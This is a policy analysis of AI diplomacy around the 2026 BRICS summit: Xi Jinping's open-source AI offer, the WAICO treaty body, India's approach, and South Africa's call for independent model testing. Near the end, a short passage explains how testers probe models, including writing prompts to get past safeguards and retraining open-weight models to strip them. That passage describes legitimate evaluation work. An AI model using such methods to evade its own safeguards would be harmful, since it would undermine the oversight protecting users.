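The leaders' promise to implement the Rio statement was not new. The foreign ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to the Rio outcomes as a whole in September 2025 and had made this specific promise in May 2026. Repeating it at a higher level adds some political weight, but the reported wording sets no timetable and does not prioritize any of the 21 guidelines. The leaders' 2025 declaration had a paragraph on AI in its part on reforming global governance. The 2026 declaration does not mention AI in that part and covers it under economic growth instead.

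New Delhi did not go further than Rio on governance, and its wording on the UN, open source and access to components is probably weaker. BRICS has not abandoned its earlier positions, however, because New Delhi also committed to the Rio statement. New Delhi went somewhat further on the use of AI in particular sectors, which is easier to agree on because it requires no government to accept limits on its own companies. The Rio guidelines included harder tasks, such as independent audits of biased systems and tools for flagging disinformation, but neither webindia123 nor Xinhua reports a step towards either.

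## Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS open-source AI community

At the Rio summit, BRICS leaders encouraged open-source AI, but the reported AI passages of the New Delhi Declaration do not mention it. President Xi Jinping of China raised open-source AI in both of his speeches at the New Delhi summit. On 12 September he proposed a BRICS initiative on AI and industry, and on 13 September he offered to start an open-source AI community for BRICS countries.

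### The two speeches

On the first day, Xi (2026), in *Jointly Shouldering the Responsibility of the Times*, told the other leaders that BRICS should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in AI. He then proposed a "BRICS initiative of AI-empowered new industrialization". New industrialisation is a Chinese policy term for industrial growth driven by advanced technology. Xi described the initiative in one sentence and named no project, industry or date. He said China hoped for more joint results in research and application, and for closer cooperation in supply chains.

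The state magazine China Today (今日中国) explained the thinking behind the proposal in October, arguing that an AI model creates economic value only when it is used in a factory, field, hospital or supply chain, and that BRICS countries have plenty of these. China presumably also has a commercial interest, since its developers need customers abroad.

Xi also responded to the United States, saying that "small yard, high fences" policies would only isolate the countries that adopt them. American officials had used that phrase for their own tight controls on a narrow set of technologies, including advanced chips.

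Xi made his open-source offer on the second day, in the summit's last meeting, officially called Session II. This was the session that partner countries and guests joined, so his audience was wider than the eleven members, although he addressed the offer to BRICS countries. News reports use different names for the meeting. Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) calls it an "outreach session", Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026) calls it the "concluding session", and Sputnik's Chinese service called it a "BRICS+" meeting.

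### A "community" or a "zone"

Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) and Raj's report of an open-source "community" describe the same offer. Xi's term in the Chinese text on 新华网 is 开源专区. The last two characters mean an area set aside for a purpose, and can also refer to a special section of a shop or website. "Zone" is the more literal translation, but China's official English text uses "community".

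The choice of translation affects how big the offer sounds. A "community" has participants who contribute and perhaps have a say in how it works, while a "dedicated section" could be just a page on an existing platform where Chinese companies post models for others to download. "Zone" can also mislead, because it suggests a territory with its own laws. Xi used a different Chinese term for special economic zones in his next initiative.

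The reports also differ on China's role. Raj wrote that China would "support the creation" of the community, which understates Xi's promise. The official English version of his second speech, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (Xi, 2026), says China "will be a pioneer in establishing" it. The Chinese verb means to go first or take the lead, so China would start building without waiting for the others. Xi did not say who would run the community afterwards.

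### What China offered and what Xi left out

Xi also offered to support cooperation on developing and applying large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. China could keep this promise by helping only with applications, for example by helping a Brazilian hospital adapt an existing Chinese model to Portuguese medical notes. Developing a new model together would require BRICS members to share data and engineers and find a great deal of compute.

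Xi also promised specialised seminars and training courses. These are the easiest part to deliver, and China already runs similar training. In 2024 Xi announced a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation, whose training has reached 105 senior officials in 58 countries, according to China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026). Training an average of fewer than two officials per country may help a ministry decide what to buy, but it won't produce the engineers needed to run a national model.

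The last element, an "open ecosystem for AI", is too vague to check.

Xi did not say where the community would be hosted. If a Chinese company hosts it, Chinese law will apply to the site, and Beijing could order the company to take a model down. Users who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies but might lose technical support.

Xi also did not specify a licence or define "open source". To qualify for the open-source exemptions in the European Union's AI Act, a developer must publish the model's weights and architecture under a licence that lets others use and modify it without monetisation (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*). Xi's offer could cover models that meet these conditions, but also weights released under a licence that forbids commercial use.

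Xi offered no money, chips or data-centre time. An open-weight model is free to download, but a government still has to pay for the hardware and staff to run it, and the poorer members may find this harder than obtaining the model.

It is also unclear who could take part. Anyone can already download many Chinese open-weight models, so a platform restricted to BRICS members would be less open than current access to those models. If the platform is open to everyone, its value will depend on what it adds, such as documentation in more languages, local training data or engineers who answer questions.

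On safety, Xi called in the same speech for a "consensus-based global AI governance framework", but he did not connect it to the community. He proposed no tests for models before publication and no procedure for dealing with a dangerous one.

### The other four initiatives

Xi's other proposals on 13 September covered trade, digital industry, manufacturing and training. The table separates what China could do largely on its own from what would need other governments to agree or take part.

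| Initiative | What China could do largely by itself | What depends on other members |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and investment | Hold a forum on trade in services in 2027 | A partnership between special economic zones, with a shared portal and coordinated policies |
| Digital industry | Build a cloud platform and offer skills training | Technology exchanges and links between companies |
| Intelligent manufacturing | Offer help with building smart factories | Factory projects and common standards |
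| Science and technology talent | Launch a youth exchange programme on innovation | An engineers' alliance and mutual recognition of competency standards |

Special economic zones are areas where a government offers investors lower taxes or simpler rules. Xi described the cloud platform as a place for training, exchanges and business contacts. It would probably be the most useful of the initiatives for AI if countries without data centres could rent computing power through it, but he did not say that it would offer any. The platform may be related to the digital cooperation network that the leaders "took note" of in their declaration the day before.

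Xu Feibiao, a researcher at a Chinese institute for international relations, called the five initiatives a tightly linked system (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026, *Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op*). He is partly right, since smart factories need trained engineers and software. But China could carry out any one without the others, and only the services forum has a date.

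### How far a speech commits anyone

The leaders adopted the joint declaration the day before Xi proposed the open-source community, so its omission from the declaration doesn't show that they rejected it. Stan's claim that the pitch "did not carry the room", which rests on that omission, is therefore unfair to Xi. The omission does show that the leaders had not endorsed the community in advance. China could have proposed it during the drafting, as it evidently did with the digital network, but whether it tried is unknown.

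The early reactions were cautious. India had not yet responded on the day of the speech, according to Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026). A Russian expert told Sputnik that China was the BRICS country able to lead on AI, and that the others should listen to its initiatives and study them seriously.

The official texts are good evidence that China made these offers publicly and at the highest level, but they do not show that another government has accepted, that Beijing has set aside money or that anyone has started building the platform. Chinese ministries will probably treat the offers as instructions, and Xi has a reason to show results by the time he hosts the next BRICS summit in 2027.

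China's record gives some reason to expect that at least part of this will happen. The China-BRICS centre was announced in 2024 and has since run courses and events. A much larger Chinese proposal for a new international organisation on AI became a signed treaty in about a year.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November, Xi said he hoped it would bring countries together on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and so supply the world with AI "public goods". In New Delhi he invited BRICS members to take part.

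WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The first 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, two months before the BRICS summit.

At least five BRICS members have signed the agreement to establish the body. China and Indonesia signed on the first day, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia and Brazil as first-day signatories too. Iran signed on 31 July, along with Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Vietnam, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The partner countries Belarus, Cuba and Kazakhstan were among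 the first signatories. AsiaOne also counted ten African countries, which could include Egypt, Ethiopia or South Africa. Stan noted that no European Union member was among the original 29.

By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature decided on 6 November to ratify the founding treaty. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to turn WAICO into a functioning body, as the business outlet Yicai reported. The Russian government published its own acceptance on 18 November, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

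Even so, it is further along than anything on AI in the New Delhi Declaration, because governments that ratify a treaty take on legal obligations. It is not a BRICS body, however, and the declaration doesn't oblige BRICS countries to join.

China argues for a new organisation on the grounds that AI is developing faster than the rules for it. In a commentary, the state newspaper Economic Daily complained that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The second complaint is fair, but a new organisation could make the fragmentation worse. In the Rio statement, BRICS leaders had put the United Nations at the core of AI governance and warned against duplication. Xi himself told the New Delhi summit that BRICS should oppose "creating rival systems".

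China responds that WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which suggests that he did not see WAICO as a hostile project. His attendance did not settle how WAICO's work would fit with the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

Membership could also strain relations with the United States. In the week of the summit, SUN MEDIA's *中國領銜金磚國家開源 AI 倡議 抗衡美國科技壟斷* (2026) linked to a report that Singapore was considering joining and that experts feared American technology sanctions in response. BRICS members that buy American chips or cloud services may have the same worry.

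### The case for accepting the offer

The plan's most obvious attraction is price. SUN MEDIA, citing another outlet, described it as a cheaper alternative to American technology. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models closed and charge for use. A government that runs an open-weight model pays for hardware, electricity and staff, but usually not for each query. Running its own model can be much cheaper for a country with many users, though a small ministry with a few hundred may still spend less by renting access to someone else's.

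Local adaptation is probably the stronger argument. Engineers can train an open-weight model further on their country's laws or medical records without sending the data abroad. Xu Shan, an expert at the China-BRICS centre, told China Daily that cooperation could bring farmers AI pest detection, help rural hospitals with diagnoses and give speakers of minority languages services in their own languages. Her centre promotes this cooperation, and she was describing possible uses, not results. But all of these uses are realistic for existing models, and commercial developers have little reason to serve a language whose speakers can't pay much.

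Xi's offer also fits an argument that Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology made in the same article while praising the Rio statement. He said that discussions of AI governance had often focused on security risks and overlooked the development gap, and that all countries must be able to use AI before anyone discusses how to regulate it. The demand for access is reasonable, but his case for delaying discussion of regulation is less convincing, because a hospital that starts using a diagnostic model needs to know on the first day whether it works for its patients.

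### Dependence, standards and censorship

A BRICS member that accepts China's models, training and cloud platform could end up depending on China as it now depends on the United States. Open weights reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the member would still need Chinese companies for each new version and its engineers would know Chinese tools best.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher in Shanghai, made a more practical case for cooperation in China Daily, saying that BRICS members bring different strengths: China has models and a full industrial chain, Russia and India have talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have many places to use AI.

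His list unintentionally supports the objection, because China supplies the technology and three of the other members supply mainly the uses. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a Fudan University report, gives security as one motive for cooperation. The Chinese edition defines security as escaping developed countries' technological stranglehold and their monopoly on rules. A second supplier helps with that because a buyer with two suppliers can bargain, but a country that simply replaced one with the other would gain much less.

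Critics can make a similar point about standards. Xi offered to help BRICS countries develop standards for smart factories, and he wants WAICO to work on technical standards for AI. If these standards follow Chinese practice, Chinese products will already meet them, while Indian or Brazilian competitors may have to redesign theirs.

Chinese officials and analysts answer that the members would write the rules together. Xi said on 13 September that "international rules must be written by all countries". Jiang Qingquan pointed to a standardisation agreement that BRICS members signed in Bengaluru in July, which he thinks will give them more weight in international standards bodies. It may well do so, but joint drafting protects the smaller members only if they send engineers who can argue with the Chinese ones. The training courses therefore matter more than they seem to, though officials trained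 in China may also come to see Chinese practice as normal.

Censorship is a more specific worry. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". The regulations don't cover services offered only abroad, but developers often release the same model in both markets. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the government's position. A school or news service in another country could use a censored model without noticing the censorship, particularly on subjects less famous than Tiananmen.

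Xi did not discuss censorship in either speech. The closest thing to a Chinese reply is the general argument that openness lets users who have the weights change the model. This works to some extent. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. But retraining takes skill and money, and engineers first have to find out which answers are slanted. It also would not help people who use the model through a Chinese company's app.

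### Reported curbs on Chinese models

Around the time of the summit, news outlets reported that Beijing might itself limit how open Chinese AI can be. Stan ran a headline saying that Beijing was weighing curbs on its own models. SUN MEDIA, summarising foreign press reports, wrote that Beijing had to balance development against security, and mentioned support for limiting access to the most powerful functions of advanced models.

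These accounts are thin and partly second-hand, and they are not evidence that China has adopted a rule. "Limiting access" could mean that Beijing stops companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, lets them publish only after a security review, or has them remove certain abilities, such as finding software flaws, before release.

Chinese officials' public statements suggest otherwise. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, criticised blacklists, closed-source systems and technical restrictions, which he said could fragment the AI supply chain and widen the technology gap, according to SUN MEDIA. His criticism is notable because his ministry would have the most obvious reason to want curbs. But it applies much better to American restrictions than to anything China does, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's plans for its own companies.

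Some limits would be defensible, because anyone can misuse a powerful open-weight model and the developer can't recall it. The European Union also treats the strongest open models differently. Stan explains that the AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model carries "systemic risk". Developers of models that do carry this risk may still publish the weights if they meet the Act's other requirements, so a Chinese ban on publication would go further.

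The effect on BRICS members would depend on which models Beijing kept closed. Smaller and older open models would still be enough for translation, farm advice or routine office work. To use the most capable models, members would have to rely on services that Chinese companies run and can withdraw, which would bring back the dependence that open weights are supposed to reduce. Xi's offer allows this, because he never promised that the community would include China's best models.

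## India's "third way" between Washington and Beijing

Seven months before Xi made his offer in New Delhi, India had hosted a world summit on AI there and set out its own approach. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) calls this approach a "third way" between Washington and Beijing. The headline of Deshbandhu's *एआई पर अमेरिका-चीन आमने-सामने* (2026), in Hindi, refers to a "balanced policy". Roughly, commentators mean that American companies sell access to closed models, China gives away open-weight models and builds institutions around them, and India would rather spread AI through cheap public services and buy from both sides.

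The phrase "third way" does not appear in the AI Impact Declaration or in news reports of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches to the BRICS summit. The declaration is about "democratizing" AI resources and opens with a Sanskrit motto on the welfare of all. It does not name a rival model that other countries ought to avoid. India had good reason to leave that comparison to journalists, because it wanted both American investment and China's signature.

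### The AI Impact Summit and its declaration

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in a yearly series that began in Britain in 2023 and continued in South Korea and France. India was the first developing country to host one. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people attended over five days, including the heads of large technology companies. While the British summit had focused on the dangers of the most advanced models, India emphasised what AI could do for ordinary people and organised the work under seven themes, which it called chakras.

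In its declaration, the AI Impact Summit (2026) attached at least one voluntary initiative to each theme.

| Theme | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying and expanding uses of AI that have worked elsewhere |
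| Trustworthy AI | Trusted AI Commons | Sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity across regions |
| Social empowerment | A platform without a name | Exchanging experience of bringing AI to more people |
| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Preparing workers and officials |
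| Energy efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | Advice on efficient and resilient systems |

Under six of the seven themes, the governments "take note" of an initiative, wording that commits them to nothing. Under the other, trustworthy AI, they "recognize" that work on the commons is under way.

The charter is the initiative most directly relevant to what poorer BRICS countries want. The governments went further than the BRICS foreign ministers had in May by recognising that affordable AI resources are critical if all countries are to develop AI as well as adopt it. But the charter promotes access "while respecting national laws", and those laws include American export controls on chips and Chinese controls on minerals. A government can therefore endorse the charter and continue to withhold chips or minerals.

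The number of endorsements grew after the summit. When the declaration came out, Daily Sabah reported 88 endorsements, from 86 countries and two international organisations. A list on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade has 89 names, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) counts 91. The embassy's list includes the United States and ten of the eleven BRICS members, including China. It omits South Africa, which may have been one of the two that joined later. Only four of the ten BRICS partner countries are on it: Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

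The American endorsement was India's main diplomatic success, because Washington had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. The declaration's wording helps explain the change, as it does not contain the words "governance" or "safety" or mention the United Nations. It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, and nothing in the declaration conflicts with that position. The United States and Paraguay, the two countries that voted that month against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, both endorsed the declaration. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel.

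Daily Sabah pointed out that the declaration held no concrete commitments. Analysts had predicted this because the summit's focus was so broad and earlier summits had produced only vague promises. The criticism is fair, though India could reply that a shared library of tools can work without a treaty as long as people contribute useful things to it. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on what the initiatives contain in a year or two, and the declaration gives none of them a budget, a host or a reporting date.

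India was party to two different positions within a year. In the Rio statement, it agreed with the other BRICS leaders that the UN should be at the core of AI governance, and in September 2026 it committed to implementing that statement. But in February 2026, as host of a summit that included the United States, it endorsed a declaration that gave the UN no role. The two texts do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that the Indian government cares less about where countries write AI rules than about having a part in the discussions.

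### What Modi said about AI at the BRICS summit

Modi spoke about AI on both days of the BRICS summit. Hindustan Times' *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session* (2026) notes that he spoke in Hindi on the second day. The English quotations vary between reports, so the exact words below deserve little weight.

On 12 September he complained that global power is a "pyramid of privilege", in which the countries at the bottom live with decisions they had no part in. IANS's *Must strive to transform Global South from 'rule-taker to rule-shaper'* (2026) reports that he wanted reform in representation, responsiveness and rule-making. He put AI under rule-making, along with cyberspace, outer space, biotechnology and critical technologies. He argued in effect that whoever leads in these fields will also set the rules for everyone else, so the Global South should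 take an equal part now.

Modi suggested that BRICS train young diplomats and policymakers from the Global South in negotiation and law, which would help with the shortage of people able to argue about technical rules. He also suggested that the members draw up ten proposals for reforming global governance and turn them into a BRICS roadmap by the next summit. IANS's *PM Modi pitches for BRICS roadmap to ensure Global South bigger say* (2026) says this gives the reform agenda "a concrete shape". The agenda now has a deadline, but Modi left the members to write the proposals, and the deadline falls in China's year as chair, so Beijing will lead the drafting. He did not say which rules he wanted for AI.

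The next day, with Xi beside him, Modi warned that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hold back shared progress. *BRICS Summit 2026* (Sam, 2026) observed that he named no country. Critical minerals are raw materials, such as rare earths, that manufacturers of electronics, batteries and weapons cannot easily replace. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so the warning about minerals plainly fits China. Modi had said much the same at the Rio summit in July 2025, when he asked that no country use such resources "as a weapon against others". In reporting that remark, The Wire (2025) noted that Chinese limits on rare-earth exports were causing shortages at the time.

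The half of Modi's sentence about technology applies at least as well to the United States. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped imports of advanced AI chips by most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but the episode showed that Washington could limit the supply of chips to India's AI industry by regulation. Modi's sentence covered both suppliers, and each could read it as a complaint about the other.

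His remedies were milder than his warning. According to IANS's *BRICS Summit* (2026), he said India had stressed "inclusivity" in adopting technology and mentioned a BRICS logistics framework that should make supply chains more reliable. Neither would stop a government from refusing an export licence. His most specific remark on AI was about a BRICS digital agriculture network, which is to fit AI, satellite and mapping data, and public digital systems to farmers' needs. He also promoted India's ideas for startups, including a possible fund, and said BRICS initiatives should be open to other developing countries.

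In Rio in 2025, Modi had been more explicit about how to govern AI. He asked BRICS to work for "responsible AI" and to give innovation the same importance as concerns about governance, according to the official summary on PMIndia. He also proposed common standards for checking whether digital content is genuine (Embassy of India, Cairo, *English Translation of Prime Minister's Statement during the BRICS Session*, 2025). Giving innovation and governance equal weight is probably still the best short statement of Indian policy, but it is a preference about regulation and has no obvious connection with steering between Washington and Beijing.

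### What India offers other countries

India's strongest offer is what officials call digital public infrastructure, which is not itself AI. Over roughly the past fifteen years, the state has built or commissioned Aadhaar, a digital identity system covering more than a billion people, and UPI, a payment network that moves money between any two bank accounts in seconds. Private companies build services on these systems but don't own them.

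Other countries already use Indian technology of this kind. Ethiopia, a BRICS member, built its national identity system on MOSIP, open-source software from an institute in Bengaluru, and the United Arab Emirates based a domestic payment card on Indian technology. These systems matter for AI because an AI service needs a way to reach people and identify them. A farmer with a digital identity, a land record and a payment account can ask a chatbot about a subsidy and then receive it. Without those systems, the chatbot can only give general advice.

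Indian researchers and campaigners have documented people who lost food rations under the same systems because a fingerprint reader failed to recognise them. If an AI model then decides who qualifies, mistakes become harder to trace. Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* (2026) makes the related point that AI systems deciding loans, diagnoses and welfare depend on "the principles they encode" as much as on compute. The article is about Xi's offer, but the point also applies to India's.

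Under the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that began in 2024, private data-centre companies supply AI chips and the government pays part of the hourly price for startups, researchers and students. The subsidy is sensible in a country where few startups can afford their own servers, but it serves users in India. India does not offer foreign governments time on its chips in the AI Impact Declaration or in the reports of Modi's BRICS speeches, so the scheme is useful to them only as an example to copy.

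Bhashini, a government platform, provides translation and speech tools for the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution, and the IndiaAI Mission supports companies that train models on Indian languages. Bangladesh and Nepal could readily use some of this work, since Bengali and Nepali are among the 22. The models don't help speakers of Amharic or Swahili, but their governments could copy the method of having volunteers and paid speakers record and check large amounts of everyday speech.

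India has no general law on AI. In guidelines published in November 2025, its technology ministry advised against passing one for now and favored applying existing laws, encouraging voluntary measures and collecting incident reports. The government is stricter about deepfakes. Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, the week of the AI summit, require platforms to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within hours. The lighter approach is attractive for small ministries because enforcing it takes few specialists. But it also depends on courts and regulators that can apply old laws to new harms, and many countries have fewer of these than India does.

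### India and China compared

China offered BRICS an open-source community, along with training and a cloud platform. The table compares this offer and China's domestic practice with India's approach.

| Point | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the model | Indian companies and institutes, some with public subsidy; foreign models are welcome too | Chinese companies, many of which publish the weights |
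| Where data sits | Payment data must stay in India; other personal data may leave unless the government names a country as off limits | Companies need official clearance to export important data or personal data in bulk; location of the BRICS platforms unknown |
| Who sets standards | Voluntary guides, and a larger say for the Global South in international rule-making | A new treaty organisation, and help with standards for smart factories |
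| What it costs a partner | Software often free; the partner pays for hardware and staff | Weights usually free; the partner pays for hardware and staff |
| Safety checks | Existing law and voluntary measures, with compulsory labels on AI-generated content | Security assessment and registration for many public services in China; none proposed for the BRICS community |

India and China differ less on ownership of AI models than their speeches suggest, because private companies own most of the models in both countries. But people all over the world already use Chinese models, so China gains customers and influence when a BRICS member adopts them. India has no comparable export, so it gives up very little by staying neutral and recommending that countries use whatever works.

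The rules on data matter most for a government that rents AI from abroad. If a hospital in Addis Ababa sends records to a service in Shanghai, Mumbai or Virginia, it has to trust foreign law in all three cases. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer's nationality matters much less. On this point Xi's offer is better than India's, because China can supply strong models that run locally and India mostly cannot yet.

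India's position on standards is easier for a third country to accept than China's, but less likely to produce any standards. Voluntary playbooks bind nobody and give no member an advantage. A treaty organisation with staff in Shanghai can write specifications that engineers have to follow, and a country outside it will have no vote on them. The two countries also offer different training. Modi wants to teach diplomats to negotiate rules, while Xi's courses are mainly about building and using AI. A small foreign ministry would benefit from both.

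Choosing an Indian path over a Chinese one makes little difference to a partner's costs, because either way the partner must find its own chips, electricity and engineers.

China regulates AI more tightly at home than India does. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public generally has to file it with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers both ordinary harms and political content, so a foreign buyer can't treat a pass as proof that a model is safe or impartial. India mostly acts after something has gone wrong. At the summit, neither country proposed independent testing of models before other BRICS members use them.

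### How India answered Xi

India did not immediately accept or reject Xi's proposal. Newspapers and analysts responded in the two days after the speech, but none of those reports amounts to an official position. Jagran wrote that, for diplomatic reasons, India does not show much enthusiasm for Chinese technology companies.

Indian newspapers were divided over China's proposal. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, collected the reactions. The Indian Express wrote that the proposal could give developing countries an alternative to the closed systems of large American companies, and noted that India had also pushed for wider access to compute, data and models. The Times of India raised concerns about security and dependence. Before the summit, Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the Indian think tank Future Shift Labs,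 had warned in Hindustan Times that replacing Western suppliers with others would not in itself make a country sovereign. After Xi's speech, a Hindustan Times editorial granted that open-weight models matter most for the Global South, whose languages and public services are not a commercial priority for "a few Californian firms".

India's conduct before the summit is a better guide to its position than the commentary. India was not among the 29 founders of WAICO, the organisation that China launched in July. AIthropology Lab's *开放不等于共享* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary, calls this notable in a year when India chaired BRICS and held its own AI summit. It concludes that the Global South has no single technology platform, only overlapping forums in which China and India cooperate while each tries to shape the rules. The September declaration praises both India's summit and Shanghai's conference,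 which supports that reading.

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers so that users' data would stay in the country. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. Together, these decisions look like a consistent policy of using open weights, keeping data in India, and staying out of institutions that others run. India will probably treat the open-source community the same way, since Indian developers can download whatever appears there without the government joining anything.

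Chinese analysts attribute the difficulty to a lack of trust. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Deng that open-source models were among the most feasible places to start, because Indian developers could adapt them to local needs without building from scratch. He also sees possible uses in health care and manufacturing. Hu Zhiyong, an India specialist at Zhejiang International Studies University, was more doubtful. He said the gap in technological capability, lingering mistrust and India's security reviews of Chinese technology and investment could keep cooperation from becoming actual projects.

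Hu is right about the obstacle, although the account, published in a Chinese state newspaper, naturally focuses more on Indian suspicion than on its causes. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley on their disputed border, and twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps within weeks. In 2025 China's limits on rare-earth magnet exports threatened production at Indian car factories. The leaders' reassurance in New Delhi that their countries are partners and not rivals is welcome, but an Indian official deciding whether to put a hospital system on a Chinese cloud will remember those export limits.

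### Is the third way a policy of its own?

India depends on American companies for much of what it needs for AI. Its data centres run largely on chips from Nvidia. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion by 2030, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses. During the AI Impact Summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, largely to reduce dependence on China.

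No Chinese company has a comparable place in India's AI industry, and India has not signed a comparable Chinese arrangement. India is also closer to Washington than to Beijing on regulation, since it prefers voluntary measures and leaves most decisions to companies.

Supporters would answer that India wants influence without joining a rigid camp, not a position halfway between the two powers. An article summarised in IANS's *India pushes to transform BRICS from talking shop to economic, tech powerhouse* (2026) describes India's aim this way, and lists Russia, the United States, Europe and Japan as partners and China as a strategic competitor. Indian diplomats have worked this way for decades and call it strategic autonomy. On this view, one policy can include American data centres, Chinese open weights and Indian language models, as long as India could manage the loss of any one of them.

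India still depends on the United States for AI chips and cloud services. It could lose access to Chinese models with some inconvenience, because copies already on Indian servers would keep working and other developers also publish model weights. If Washington restricted chips or the American cloud companies withdrew, Indian AI firms would have no equivalent supplier. Building models and subsidising compute at home will slowly reduce this dependence, but the subsidised compute runs mostly on American chips.

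India's approach includes public digital infrastructure, which neither the United States nor China offers. American companies generally own the identity and payment services their customers use, and in China two private companies, Ant Group and Tencent, dominate everyday payments through Alipay and WeChat Pay. India showed that a state can keep the base layer public and still let private firms compete on top of it. Other governments have adopted this approach, and it would remain useful whichever country's AI models ran on top. For AI models and chips, the subjects of Xi's proposal and the American export rules, the third way has so far mostly meant keeping both countries interested in supplying India.

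The strategy also suits India better than most of the countries it hopes to lead. Google and Microsoft court its market of 1.4 billion people, and China has reasons to want that market open to its companies. Ethiopia or Bolivia can reuse India's identity software, but they can't expect two powers to compete over their data centres.

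## What South Africa and other members asked for, and what China offered them

South Africa buys most of its advanced AI from abroad and has a much smaller market to bargain with than India. At the New Delhi summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa asked for an international body to test AI systems independently, which neither China nor India had offered. That weekend, his science minister was in Shanghai arranging closer cooperation on AI with China.

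### Ramaphosa's proposal

Ramaphosa put the idea forward in *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa* on 13 September, the day Xi Jinping offered to start an open-source AI community. He began with what AI could do for medicine, farming and schools, then listed the dangers that AI developers describe: help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, manipulation, mass surveillance, lost jobs, and eventually systems that people may struggle to control. allAfrica's *South Africa: Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements* (2026), a Daily Maverick report, noted that several AI executives had just called for a global slowdown in AI development.

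Ramaphosa cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, and agreed with him that AI companies should face outside checks, audits and government authority. This was shrewd, because a developer's warning about its own products is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a country that has fallen behind. Ramaphosa did not mention that Amodei also favours strict limits on chip sales to China.

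Besides the testing body, Ramaphosa asked for principles of human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable, and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. The proposal takes up two sentences of a speech that also covers disasters, minerals, vaccines and local currencies. He named no host, budget, timetable or means of enforcement, so the best guide to how it could work is what regulators and testers already do elsewhere.

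### How each part could work

To evaluate a model, testers give it a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure, and record how far it gets. They also write prompts to get past its safeguards. With an open-weight model, they can do all this on their own machines without asking the developer. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what a criminal could do with it. With a closed model, they can only use the public service, after release and with the company's filters in place. To test it earlier or more deeply, they need the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to give them access.

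BRICS has no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make most of the leading closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release under voluntary agreements, but Britain is a close ally of the United States. The American companies would probably refuse to give early access to a body that included China and Russia, and Washington might forbid them to give it. Chinese developers would be more likely to cooperate if Beijing told them to.

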